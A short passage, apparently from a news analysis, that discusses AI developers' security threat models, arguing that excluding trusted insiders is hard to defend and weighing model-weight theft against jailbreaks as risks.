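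The exclusion of trusted employees is harder to defend than the focus on weights. Anthropic recommends that, once AI can automate research, the industry should ensure that even insiders with the greatest access, up to a company's chief executive, can't do much more to cause a catastrophe. It has said AI could reach that point as soon as early 2027. Its August report also gives a reason to expect more attempts at theft. As developers check their customers more carefully and make their models harder to imitate, stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison. Anthropic argued in 2025 that jailbreaks were the likelier danger, but that argument weakens as its defences against jailbreaks improve.
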